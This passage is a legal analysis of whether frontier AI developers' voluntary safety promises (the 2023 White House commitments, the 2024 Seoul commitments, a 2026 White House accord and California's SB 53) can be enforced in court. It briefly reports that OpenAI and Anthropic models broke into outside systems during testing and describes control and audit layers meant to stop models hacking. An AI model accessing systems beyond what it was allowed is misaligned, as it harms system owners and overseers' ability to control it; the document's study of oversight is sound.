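# Legal routes to enforcing frontier AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

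## What turns a public promise into a legal duty

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI have made public promises about safety. Seven, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made one set at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen organisations made another at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous abilities, tell the public something about the results, and protect the models from theft.

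Voluntary commitments are public safety promises that no statute required developers to make. No statute makes the White House or Seoul promises binding as such, and breaking a public promise is not in itself illegal. A promise gains legal force only when a more general law applies to it, such as the law against deceiving consumers, the law on selling shares or the law of contract. Each of these laws protects different people.

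### Developers, frameworks and thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Because that level keeps changing, drafters have defined it in different ways. The 2023 commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mostly covered models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the points of comparison. The Seoul text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. SB 53, a 2025 California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its developer as "large" if annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A court can apply these numerical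 thresholds more easily than the phrase "more powerful overall", whose application expert witnesses could dispute at length.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publicly states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model poses them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares several of these frameworks. The developers promise to test whether a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. If it is, they promise tighter safeguards on its use and tighter security for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a thief would need to copy to have the model. The frameworks also set conditions for halting development or release if those measures fall short.

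A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, such as the point at which a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrasted it with a risk threshold, which limits harm more directly. For example, a risk threshold might require that a system not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They regard the risk threshold as more principled, but the capability threshold is more practical in one respect, because a developer can test what a model is able to do but can only estimate what criminals will do with it.

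Thresholds vary a good deal in how much an outsider can check. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes High as covering abilities that worsen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as covering abilities that open new ones. According to the same survey, Anthropic had not published its definitions of some thresholds, and it shared its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities only with selected bodies. There may be good security reasons for that, but nobody outside can tell whether a company has crossed an unpublished threshold, and a plaintiff would first have to obtain the company's files.

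### Why governments asked for promises

In the United States, the executive branch lacked the power to demand much more than voluntary commitments. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that the government would need legislation both to hire experts and to gain the authority to hold companies to account. Nobody could count on Congress to pass it soon. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that party politics so often impedes American AI legislation that voluntary commitments might be the strongest step available.

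The administration presented the promises as a stopgap. Its text describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies signed up that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the commitments as immediate steps while regulatory action was under way. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), European Union leaders also wanted voluntary commitments in the meantime, even though the EU was much closer to having a statute.

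Britain had a different reason for not rushing to regulate. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told the Royal Society that the country was holding back partly from a presumption in favour of innovation and partly because legislators could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also said that nobody should rely on developers "marking their own homework". He reconciled these views through a new government body, the AI Safety Institute, which would test the models itself.

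The Institute cannot compel disclosure or block a release (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*), so its access depends on the developers' goodwill. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

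The voluntary stopgap has lasted longer than its makers suggested it would. In June 2026 the federal government was still requesting, rather than requiring, that AI companies submit their products for review (NPR, *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review*, 2026).

California is the important exception. After vetoing SB 1047, a broad bill on frontier models, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes a company's own document legally binding. The law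 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the grounds for them.

The duty is narrow because the developer chooses most of its content. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but does not require the company to use any. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved when it releases a model, but it could presumably report no involvement without breaking the law if its framework promised none. The company may also change its framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The duty to comply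 does not cover promises that a company made at the White House, in Seoul or in a blog post but left out of its framework. SB 53 addresses those promises only by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### One broken promise and four questions

Press coverage in July 2023 tended to assume that voluntary commitments were unenforceable. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* said the commitments "are not enforceable". Lawyers were less sure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* agreed that the announcement contained no enforcement mechanism, but warned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could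 still act against a company that broke a public promise. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, went further in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, arguing that the FTC could enforce the pledges "for what they are".

The disagreement continues. In 2026 Rost rated the accountability of voluntary commitments as "failing", arguing that no outside body can make a developer justify its safety decisions or impose consequences for bad ones. He stresses that his ratings are one analyst's judgement. This rating is right about what the commitments themselves provide. But it is too sweeping as a description of the developers' whole legal position if Kelley Drye is correct about the FTC, and it is hard to reconcile with the words "comply with" in SB 53.

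A simple case helps test who is right. A company publishes the sentence "outside experts will test every new frontier model before release", then releases a new frontier model that no outsider has tested. Can anyone sue the company over that sentence, and what could they win?

Whether a company's public promise becomes an enforceable legal duty depends largely on whom the company made it to, whether it is definite enough to break, whether anyone relied on it or it was material, and who may sue.

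The audience for a commitment depends on where it appears. On a public website, it addresses anyone who might use the product. In a customer's contract, it is a promise to that customer, and in a share prospectus, it is a statement to potential investors. The White House commitments are harder to classify. Executives affirmed them in public at the president's invitation, but the text lists nothing that the government gave in exchange and describes duties to "the public" rather than to any specific person or group. At least some of the companies then posted the commitments on their own websites, as Kelley Drye observed, so customers could see them too.

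A vague promise protects the company that makes it. Courts use the word puffery for statements too vague or aspirational to count as claims of fact. One White House commitment is to "prioritize" research on societal risks, and a developer with two people on the subject could claim to have kept it. The commitment to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope is more definite, because a company has either published the report or not. Kelley Drye also counted the promises of internal and external testing as definite, but their wording is softer than that suggests. The companies undertook to develop a testing regime "drawing on independent domain experts". O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing, and Bloomberg Government noted that no outside group had to approve a release. The sentence in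 the example is firmer because it includes "every" and "before release", but it still leaves room for argument about who counts as an outside expert and how much work amounts to a test.

Reliance and materiality both connect the promise to someone's decision. Reliance means that a particular person acted because of the promise, as a hospital would if it chose this company's model over a rival's because of the promised testing. A statement is material if it would be likely to affect the decision of the consumer or investor to whom the company made it, so proving materiality doesn't require finding someone who relied on it. That difference matters a great deal for safety promises, because few people who use a chatbot have read its maker's safety pages, and someone who never saw a promise has not relied on it.

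Even a definite, material promise is hard to enforce in court unless the law gives someone the right to sue over it. Some laws leave enforcement to a public agency, which may decline to bring a strong case because it lacks staff or political will. Others let private people sue but require them to show a loss of their own. Releasing an untested model may slightly increase the risk to millions of people without causing any of them a financial loss they could prove.

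### The routes to court

Five general bodies of law might apply to the example.

Federal deception law rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Roughly, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so consumers cannot sue under it. FTC cases usually end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company and carries civil penalties for violations.

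States have their own consumer laws, which Kelley Drye calls "virtually identical" in the authority they give. State attorneys general usually bring the cases, though many states also let consumers sue. Courts can fine a company, order it to stop the unlawful conduct or make it repay customers.

Securities law applies to what a company tells investors. People who bought or sold the company's securities can sue, and they usually seek damages for their losses. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can also sue for penalties and court orders.

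Under contract law, a customer whose agreement contains the promise can claim damages if the company breaks it, and occasionally a court order requiring the company to keep it. Someone outside the agreement can sue for breach only as a third-party beneficiary, and must show that the parties meant to benefit them.

Promissory estoppel lets a person who has no contract enforce a promise if they reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. A court may enforce the company's promise in full, or award only what that person lost by relying on it.

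## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

Each of these routes requires a statement that a company has broken or that was false when made. American developers have signed two texts at the White House that might contain such a statement. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to a three-page list of eight commitments, and nine more joined later. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

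### The eight commitments

Each commitment in the 2023 text has a heading followed by a paragraph or two of detail, and the verb in the heading is often stronger or weaker than the verbs in the detail. The table gives the main operative words of each commitment and the clearest way a company could break it. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.

| Commitment | Operative words | Plainest breach |
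|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | "commit to internal and external red-teaming" | Releasing a major new model that no outsider has tested |
| 2. Information sharing | "work toward"; "establish or join a forum" | Joining no forum |
| 3. Security of model weights | "invest in"; "limiting access"; "establishing" an insider threat programme | Giving the weights to staff who do not need them |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | "establishing" bounties, contests or prizes | Offering no reward of any kind |
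| 5. Marking AI-made sound and images | "agree to develop robust mechanisms" | Hard to identify without a deadline |
| 6. Public reporting | "commit to publish reports" | Releasing a significant new model without a report |
| 7. Research on societal risks | "prioritize"; "commit generally to empowering" | None obvious |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | "agree to support" | None obvious |

The commitment on public reporting is the firmest, because anyone can check online whether a report exists. However, a report with little detail would probably satisfy it, because reports only "should include" safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, and companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

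Rewards for reporting flaws and membership of a forum on safety standards are nearly as easy to check, although one small prize might satisfy the commitment on rewards. But the promise to join a forum comes under the heading "work toward information sharing", and a company could work toward sharing for years without sharing anything.

The commitment on model weights opens with the weak phrase "invest in", but its later terms are more specific. Companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which includes limiting access to people whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. A company that let every engineer copy the weights would breach the commitment, but outsiders would find out only if an employee spoke up or someone stole the weights.

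The red-teaming commitment has a firm heading, but the text beneath it commits the companies only to "developing" a testing regime for major releases. They also undertake to give "significant attention" to risks such as biological and cyber threats and a model's capacity to copy itself. In its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said the companies were committing to test their systems "before their release", as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted at the time. The list of commitments sets no such deadline. Because the statement in the announcement was the government's, a plaintiff would have a stronger case against a company that had repeated it on its own website.

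The commitment on marking AI-made content has a loophole. It covers systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, so a company that never finishes the watermark doesn't have to apply it. The company would still have agreed to develop one, but with no deadline.

Nothing in the last two commitments looks enforceable. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children, and they agree to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. It is hard to see how a company could break these promises without closing the relevant teams.

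### Which models, and for how long

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The limit is awkward for anyone trying to enforce the text, because the words "in scope" or "within scope" appear in the commitments on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reports, which contain nearly everything definite in the document. The commitments on societal research and great challenges have no such limit, but they contain little that a company could break.

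The meaning of "current" is also unclear. The examples in the text, such as GPT-4, suggest a fixed threshold set in July 2023. On that reading, the commitments would cover almost every flagship model of recent years. A company's lawyers would prefer a moving threshold, under which a model counts only if it outperforms everything on the market when it is released. A developer that was always slightly behind its best rival could then release model after model without having to report on them.

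The White House changed this wording when eight more companies signed in September 2023. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the new version covered models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A model now had to surpass only its own developer's best, which matters for companies such as Salesforce or Adobe that might never have released a model that counted under the July wording. The new test is also easier for a court to apply, since companies tend to advertise a new model as their best yet. It still leaves out smaller and cheaper models. A plaintiff suing one of the original seven companies would probably have to argue from the July wording, unless that company had adopted the later version.

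The companies state only that they "intend" the commitments to last until similar regulations come into force. An intention is weaker than a promise, and the text does not specify whose regulations count. A developer might argue that California's SB 53 ended some of its commitments in January 2026. Even if it did, others would remain, such as the promise to mark AI-made images, because the parts of SB 53 that resemble the commitments concern catastrophic risk. The remaining commitments have no fixed end date, so a company cannot simply wait for them to expire.

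President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). This did not cancel the companies' 2023 commitments, which never depended on the order. All the companies except Apple, which signed late, had made their commitments before Biden issued it. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that Biden followed up with the order because voluntary pledges alone would not be enough. AGORA's catalogue lists the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to government rather than to companies. Wang and colleagues also treat the commitments as having survived. The revocation may even have prolonged them, because it removed one of the few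 federal measures that a company could have described as regulation on the same issues.

### What the companies could show for their promises

Wang and colleagues also examined whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. A company earned a point only if the researchers found material of its own, available by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

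The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, Amazon and Meta with 67% each, and IBM with 53%. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined that September. Even the second group had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspected that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business was closer to what the commitments described.

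The differences between commitments were larger. Marking AI-made content averaged 92%, but many companies earned those points because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Public reporting averaged 64%, research on societal risks 55% and information sharing 53%. Red-teaming and addressing society's greatest challenges averaged 35% each, and rewarding outside reports of flaws averaged 34%. Security of model weights came last. The paper gives its average as both 17% and 23%, depending on whether Palantir gets zero or full marks.

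A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. A developer may run an excellent insider threat programme and have good reason not to describe it. As the researchers acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to disclose what they were doing, so a low score on that commitment comes closest to evidence of a breach. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. OpenAI had a high total score but missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

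Even these gaps would not prove a case. A competent defence lawyer would point out that a report only "should include" safety evaluations and limitations, and that the researchers scored each company's flagship model, which may not have been more powerful than the industry frontier.

The scoring was generous in some respects. Companies kept their points even when their other actions seemed to contradict the promise. For example, Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

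The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the scores, which may be the figure that would interest a judge most, since both had the same text and the same pool of documents. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments and uneven detail in what the companies had published. Expert witnesses paid by opposing sides in a lawsuit would probably not agree more often.

Several companies have also published accounts of how they are meeting the commitments, and these may be easier to sue over than the commitments themselves. Documents can disprove a company's claim that it has already done something, whereas a company that has only committed to doing it can reply that the work is still under way. Salesforce, for example, pointed to its bug bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information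 sharing by publishing material about its models, although Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond publication. Neither company's claim is necessarily false.

### One page in 2026

The accord is much shorter than the 2023 text, at 308 words according to AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage*. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon did not sign either. Of the two texts, only the 2023 commitments could be held against Microsoft and Amazon, and only the accord could be held against xAI.

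The companies signed after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The accord sets out four layers of protection. The first is internal controls on what models can do during training and deployment, including controls to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

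The 2023 promises about testing and reporting concern public releases, whereas the accord's first layer covers a model that causes trouble during training, before any release. The board committee is also new. However, the companies need not publish the results of their audits, as PYMNTS notes, so the most easily checked promise of 2023 has no equivalent in the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also lacks an official auditor and a single method of testing.

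Sanger reported that the companies had also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The third layer is worded more loosely, calling for work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who might visit once a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed to embedded evaluators earlier in September, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, but he did so in a post on X, which a plaintiff would have to rely on.

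The accord's verbs have attracted the most criticism. It introduces its four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements for the federal committee that screens foreign investment, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because nobody can prove them false. He found that the accord uses the stronger word "will" for only one undertaking, that the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices.

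Martin is right about most of the page, but the companies end it in firmer language. They call the controls and audits critical to a safe future, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). "This" can only mean implementing the controls and audits, and the document is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so a signatory could not easily claim that it had merely given an opinion about what AI companies in general ought to do. But "are committed" can describe an attitude as well as a promise, and the accord has no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing by 2028 could say that it was still committed.

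Other critics focused on what the companies had left undefined. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety themselves and face no consequences for a breach, Nautilus reported. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, pointed out that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". AI Central argued that every signatory already had all four layers in place and that the companies had publicly demanded more of themselves earlier that month.

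Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a "significant positive step", though he has an obvious interest in that view. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes a more detached case for it. The article agrees that the document creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, but considers it noteworthy because some of the world's largest technology companies have endorsed the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Congress could build on that. It is already considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

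These views are compatible, since a text can be useless in court today and still help to shape a statute later. But the 2023 commitments give reason to doubt that this will happen. The White House also called those a first step. Biden's executive order followed, but Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, and by September 2026 the White House was again collecting voluntary signatures.

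### Sentences that could support a claim

The strongest case under either text would be against a company that signed in September 2023 and then released its most powerful model yet without publishing a report on it. The promise is definite, the model would be in scope, and anyone could see the breach. Even then, someone with the right to sue would have to persuade a court that the missing report mattered to customers. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interviewed for WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), named the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices as the main means of enforcement he knew of.

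A company that offered no rewards for outside reports of flaws would be almost as exposed. The commitment to external red-teaming could also support a claim, but probably only if the company had used no outside testers, because a few days' work by one consultant might satisfy the wording. The promises about access to weights and insider threats are specific enough for a court to apply, but evidence of a breach would be hard to get. A private plaintiff would struggle to start a case without internal documents, whereas a public agency may be able to demand them before it sues.

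The accord's closing sentence, read together with the layers on auditors and boards, has the most legal potential of any in the document. Whether a company has an outside auditor or an independent board committee for this purpose is a yes-or-no question, and a company that still had neither after a year or two would have trouble explaining what it had committed to. The accord also refers to building trust with "customers and the public", which would help to rebut any suggestion that the companies were speaking only to the President.

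The first layer is less promising for a plaintiff than its literal wording suggests. A court would more likely read a commitment to ensure that models do not hack other people's systems as a commitment to have controls aimed at preventing hacking than as one that every such incident breaches. The company would then argue about whether its controls were "robust".

The commitment to meet regularly is clear, but consumers do not choose a chatbot on that basis. Keeping the commitment could also expose the companies to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring warn that joint standard-setting may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

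The remaining language is aspirational. The 2023 commitments use "work toward", "prioritize", "commit generally" and "agree to support", and the 2026 accord uses "we believe". A court would probably treat the 2023 phrases as puffery. Statements of belief are slightly different, because a company misstates its belief if it holds the opposite one. If executives had privately called outside audits a waste of time while signing a page that described them as critical, a plaintiff might have some basis for a claim, but would first need to obtain the executives' messages.

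## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced another set of safety promises by AI developers. The White House list of 2023 consisted mostly of American companies, but the sixteen original signatories in Seoul also included Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Unlike either White House document, the Seoul text contains a deadline and a promise to stop.

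### Three outcomes and eight paragraphs

The companies first commit to developing and deploying frontier models responsibly, and to showing how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. In AGORA's copy of the text, they also affirm a list of "current best practices" that repeats most of the White House commitments, including the one on public reporting. The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes".

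Five of the eight paragraphs cover the first outcome, that companies manage risk effectively. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. Paragraph III covers how the company will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights. Paragraph IV covers what happens if a model reaches a threshold anyway, and paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

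The second outcome, accountability, has only paragraph VI, which commits companies to follow the first five paragraphs and assign enough staff and money to do so. Under the third outcome, transparency, paragraph VII commits companies to tell the public how they are carrying out the other promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics help assess the risks of their models. A company could say that no outsiders are involved, but it has to give an answer, because paragraph VIII has no exception for secrets.

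The Seoul text is worded more firmly than the 2023 White House commitments. Each group of paragraphs opens with "They will", whereas the White House text often used weaker verbs. But some of the detail is softer. Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a developer that used no outside evaluators could argue that it had not found them appropriate.

Paragraph IV commits each company to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. Taken literally, this is a large promise, since it covers training a model as well as releasing it. The UK government's press release for the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), prominently featured the promise. In the release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but added that other regulatory measures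 would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

In practice, the company controls almost everything that could trigger its promise to stop. It sets the thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It also judges whether its safeguards are good enough, because paragraph IV lets it continue if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The preamble also allows companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs to "evolve", which on its face includes the promise to stop.

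Under the Seoul commitments, a company that changes its approach "will provide transparency on this, including [its] reasons, through public updates". A developer may therefore be free to weaken a safeguard such as a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it would break the commitments if it did so without disclosing the change.

### Twenty signatories and one deadline

On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the British government added more organisations to its official page for the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. The newcomers appear to have been 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks who has published a framework. The table shows METR's findings.

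| Position on METR's list | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax, Nvidia |

Eleven of the twenty signatories had published something that METR counted as a framework. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, before the deadline was set. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

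Seven companies had published no safety framework. METR's page is undated, but it includes the companies that joined in February 2025, so METR compiled it no earlier than a few days before the deadline. The seven had therefore either missed the deadline or were about to, though some may have published since. Those that joined in February have a partial excuse if they signed only a few days before the summit.

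xAI's draft is an awkward case. The Seoul text required a company to publish a framework, and xAI had published one. But a company that still calls its document a draft has not clearly undertaken to follow it, and it could plausibly claim that the final version would be different. METR also warns that including a document in its list is no endorsement of the contents. A thin framework met the deadline as well as a thorough one did.

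The Seoul promise to publish now matters less for the largest American developers, because California's SB 53 makes publication a legal duty. The promise still matters for developers below that law's revenue threshold or outside California's jurisdiction.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known allegation of a breach concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the card had still not appeared two weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, traced the promise of such reports to the 2023 White House commitments and to later pledges on a G7 code of conduct. Reporters asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed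 AI Safety Institute) or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google's statement did not address the question, although the company had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card. The company denied reneging on its commitments and said a more detailed technical report would follow, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, which summarizes Fortune's later coverage.

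On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of violating its commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign group PauseAI organised their open letter to the laboratory's chief executive, Sir Demis Hassabis. According to TIME, the signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They called the release a "dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

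PauseAI's letter *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) relied on paragraph VIII. That was a good choice, because the paragraph is definite and Google had not answered a direct question about outside testing. But the paragraph does not require a company to explain how it works with outside testers when it releases a model, or to do so separately for each model. Google could have pointed to any general account of that work, or explained it later.

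Some five months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after the release. This partly answered the question of who had tested the model, but the answer was embarrassing because the government institute had received the model too late to warn anyone before the public could use it.

Even so, late access was probably not a breach. Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, but says only that they "should" consider results from government evaluators, as appropriate. Google could have done all the required testing itself. The parliamentarians had a better argument about the missing model card, since the companies had affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. But the text again sets no time limit, and the only date in the commitments is the Paris summit,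 so a six-page model card after three weeks may be enough to comply.

So the complaint was fair as political criticism but weaker as an allegation that Google had broken a specific promise. The commitments also set no penalty and name no body that could have heard the parliamentarians' complaint, so Google was free to ignore their letter.

### Neither a treaty nor a contract

The Seoul commitments were made by companies and research organisations, so they are not a treaty, which is an agreement between states or international organisations. The states at the summit adopted their own document, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union "affirm [their] common dedication" to cooperating on AI. They only "note" the companies' promises, which does not make those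 promises obligations under international law.

A lawyer could argue that the commitments form a contract with one of the host governments, because the companies "agreed" to them and "undertake" to follow them, and the British government announced that it had "secured" them. But English law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and the text contains no promise by either government. The parties must also have intended to create legal relations, and the companies called their commitments voluntary. South Korean law does not require an exchange in the same way, so the argument there would depend more on that intention.

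The rest of the document also does not resemble a contract. It has no governing law, remedy or dispute clause, and it does not say that the companies owe performance to the governments. Most of its references to governments are to a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Zhipu's home government is that of China, which was not one of the summit's hosts.

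British officials did not treat the commitments as binding either. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". After that reply, it would be odd for the British government to argue that it had signed a contract in Seoul.

### The European and British rules on codes of conduct

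Consumer law offers a more promising route because it has a rule specifically for voluntary promises that businesses advertise. The rule comes from the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states apply through their own legislation. The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that sets out the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound by it.

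Breaking a code is not automatically unlawful. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union directive, a breach is misleading only if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm" and compliance can be verified. The trader must also have indicated in a commercial practice that it is bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to make the average consumer take a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have taken.

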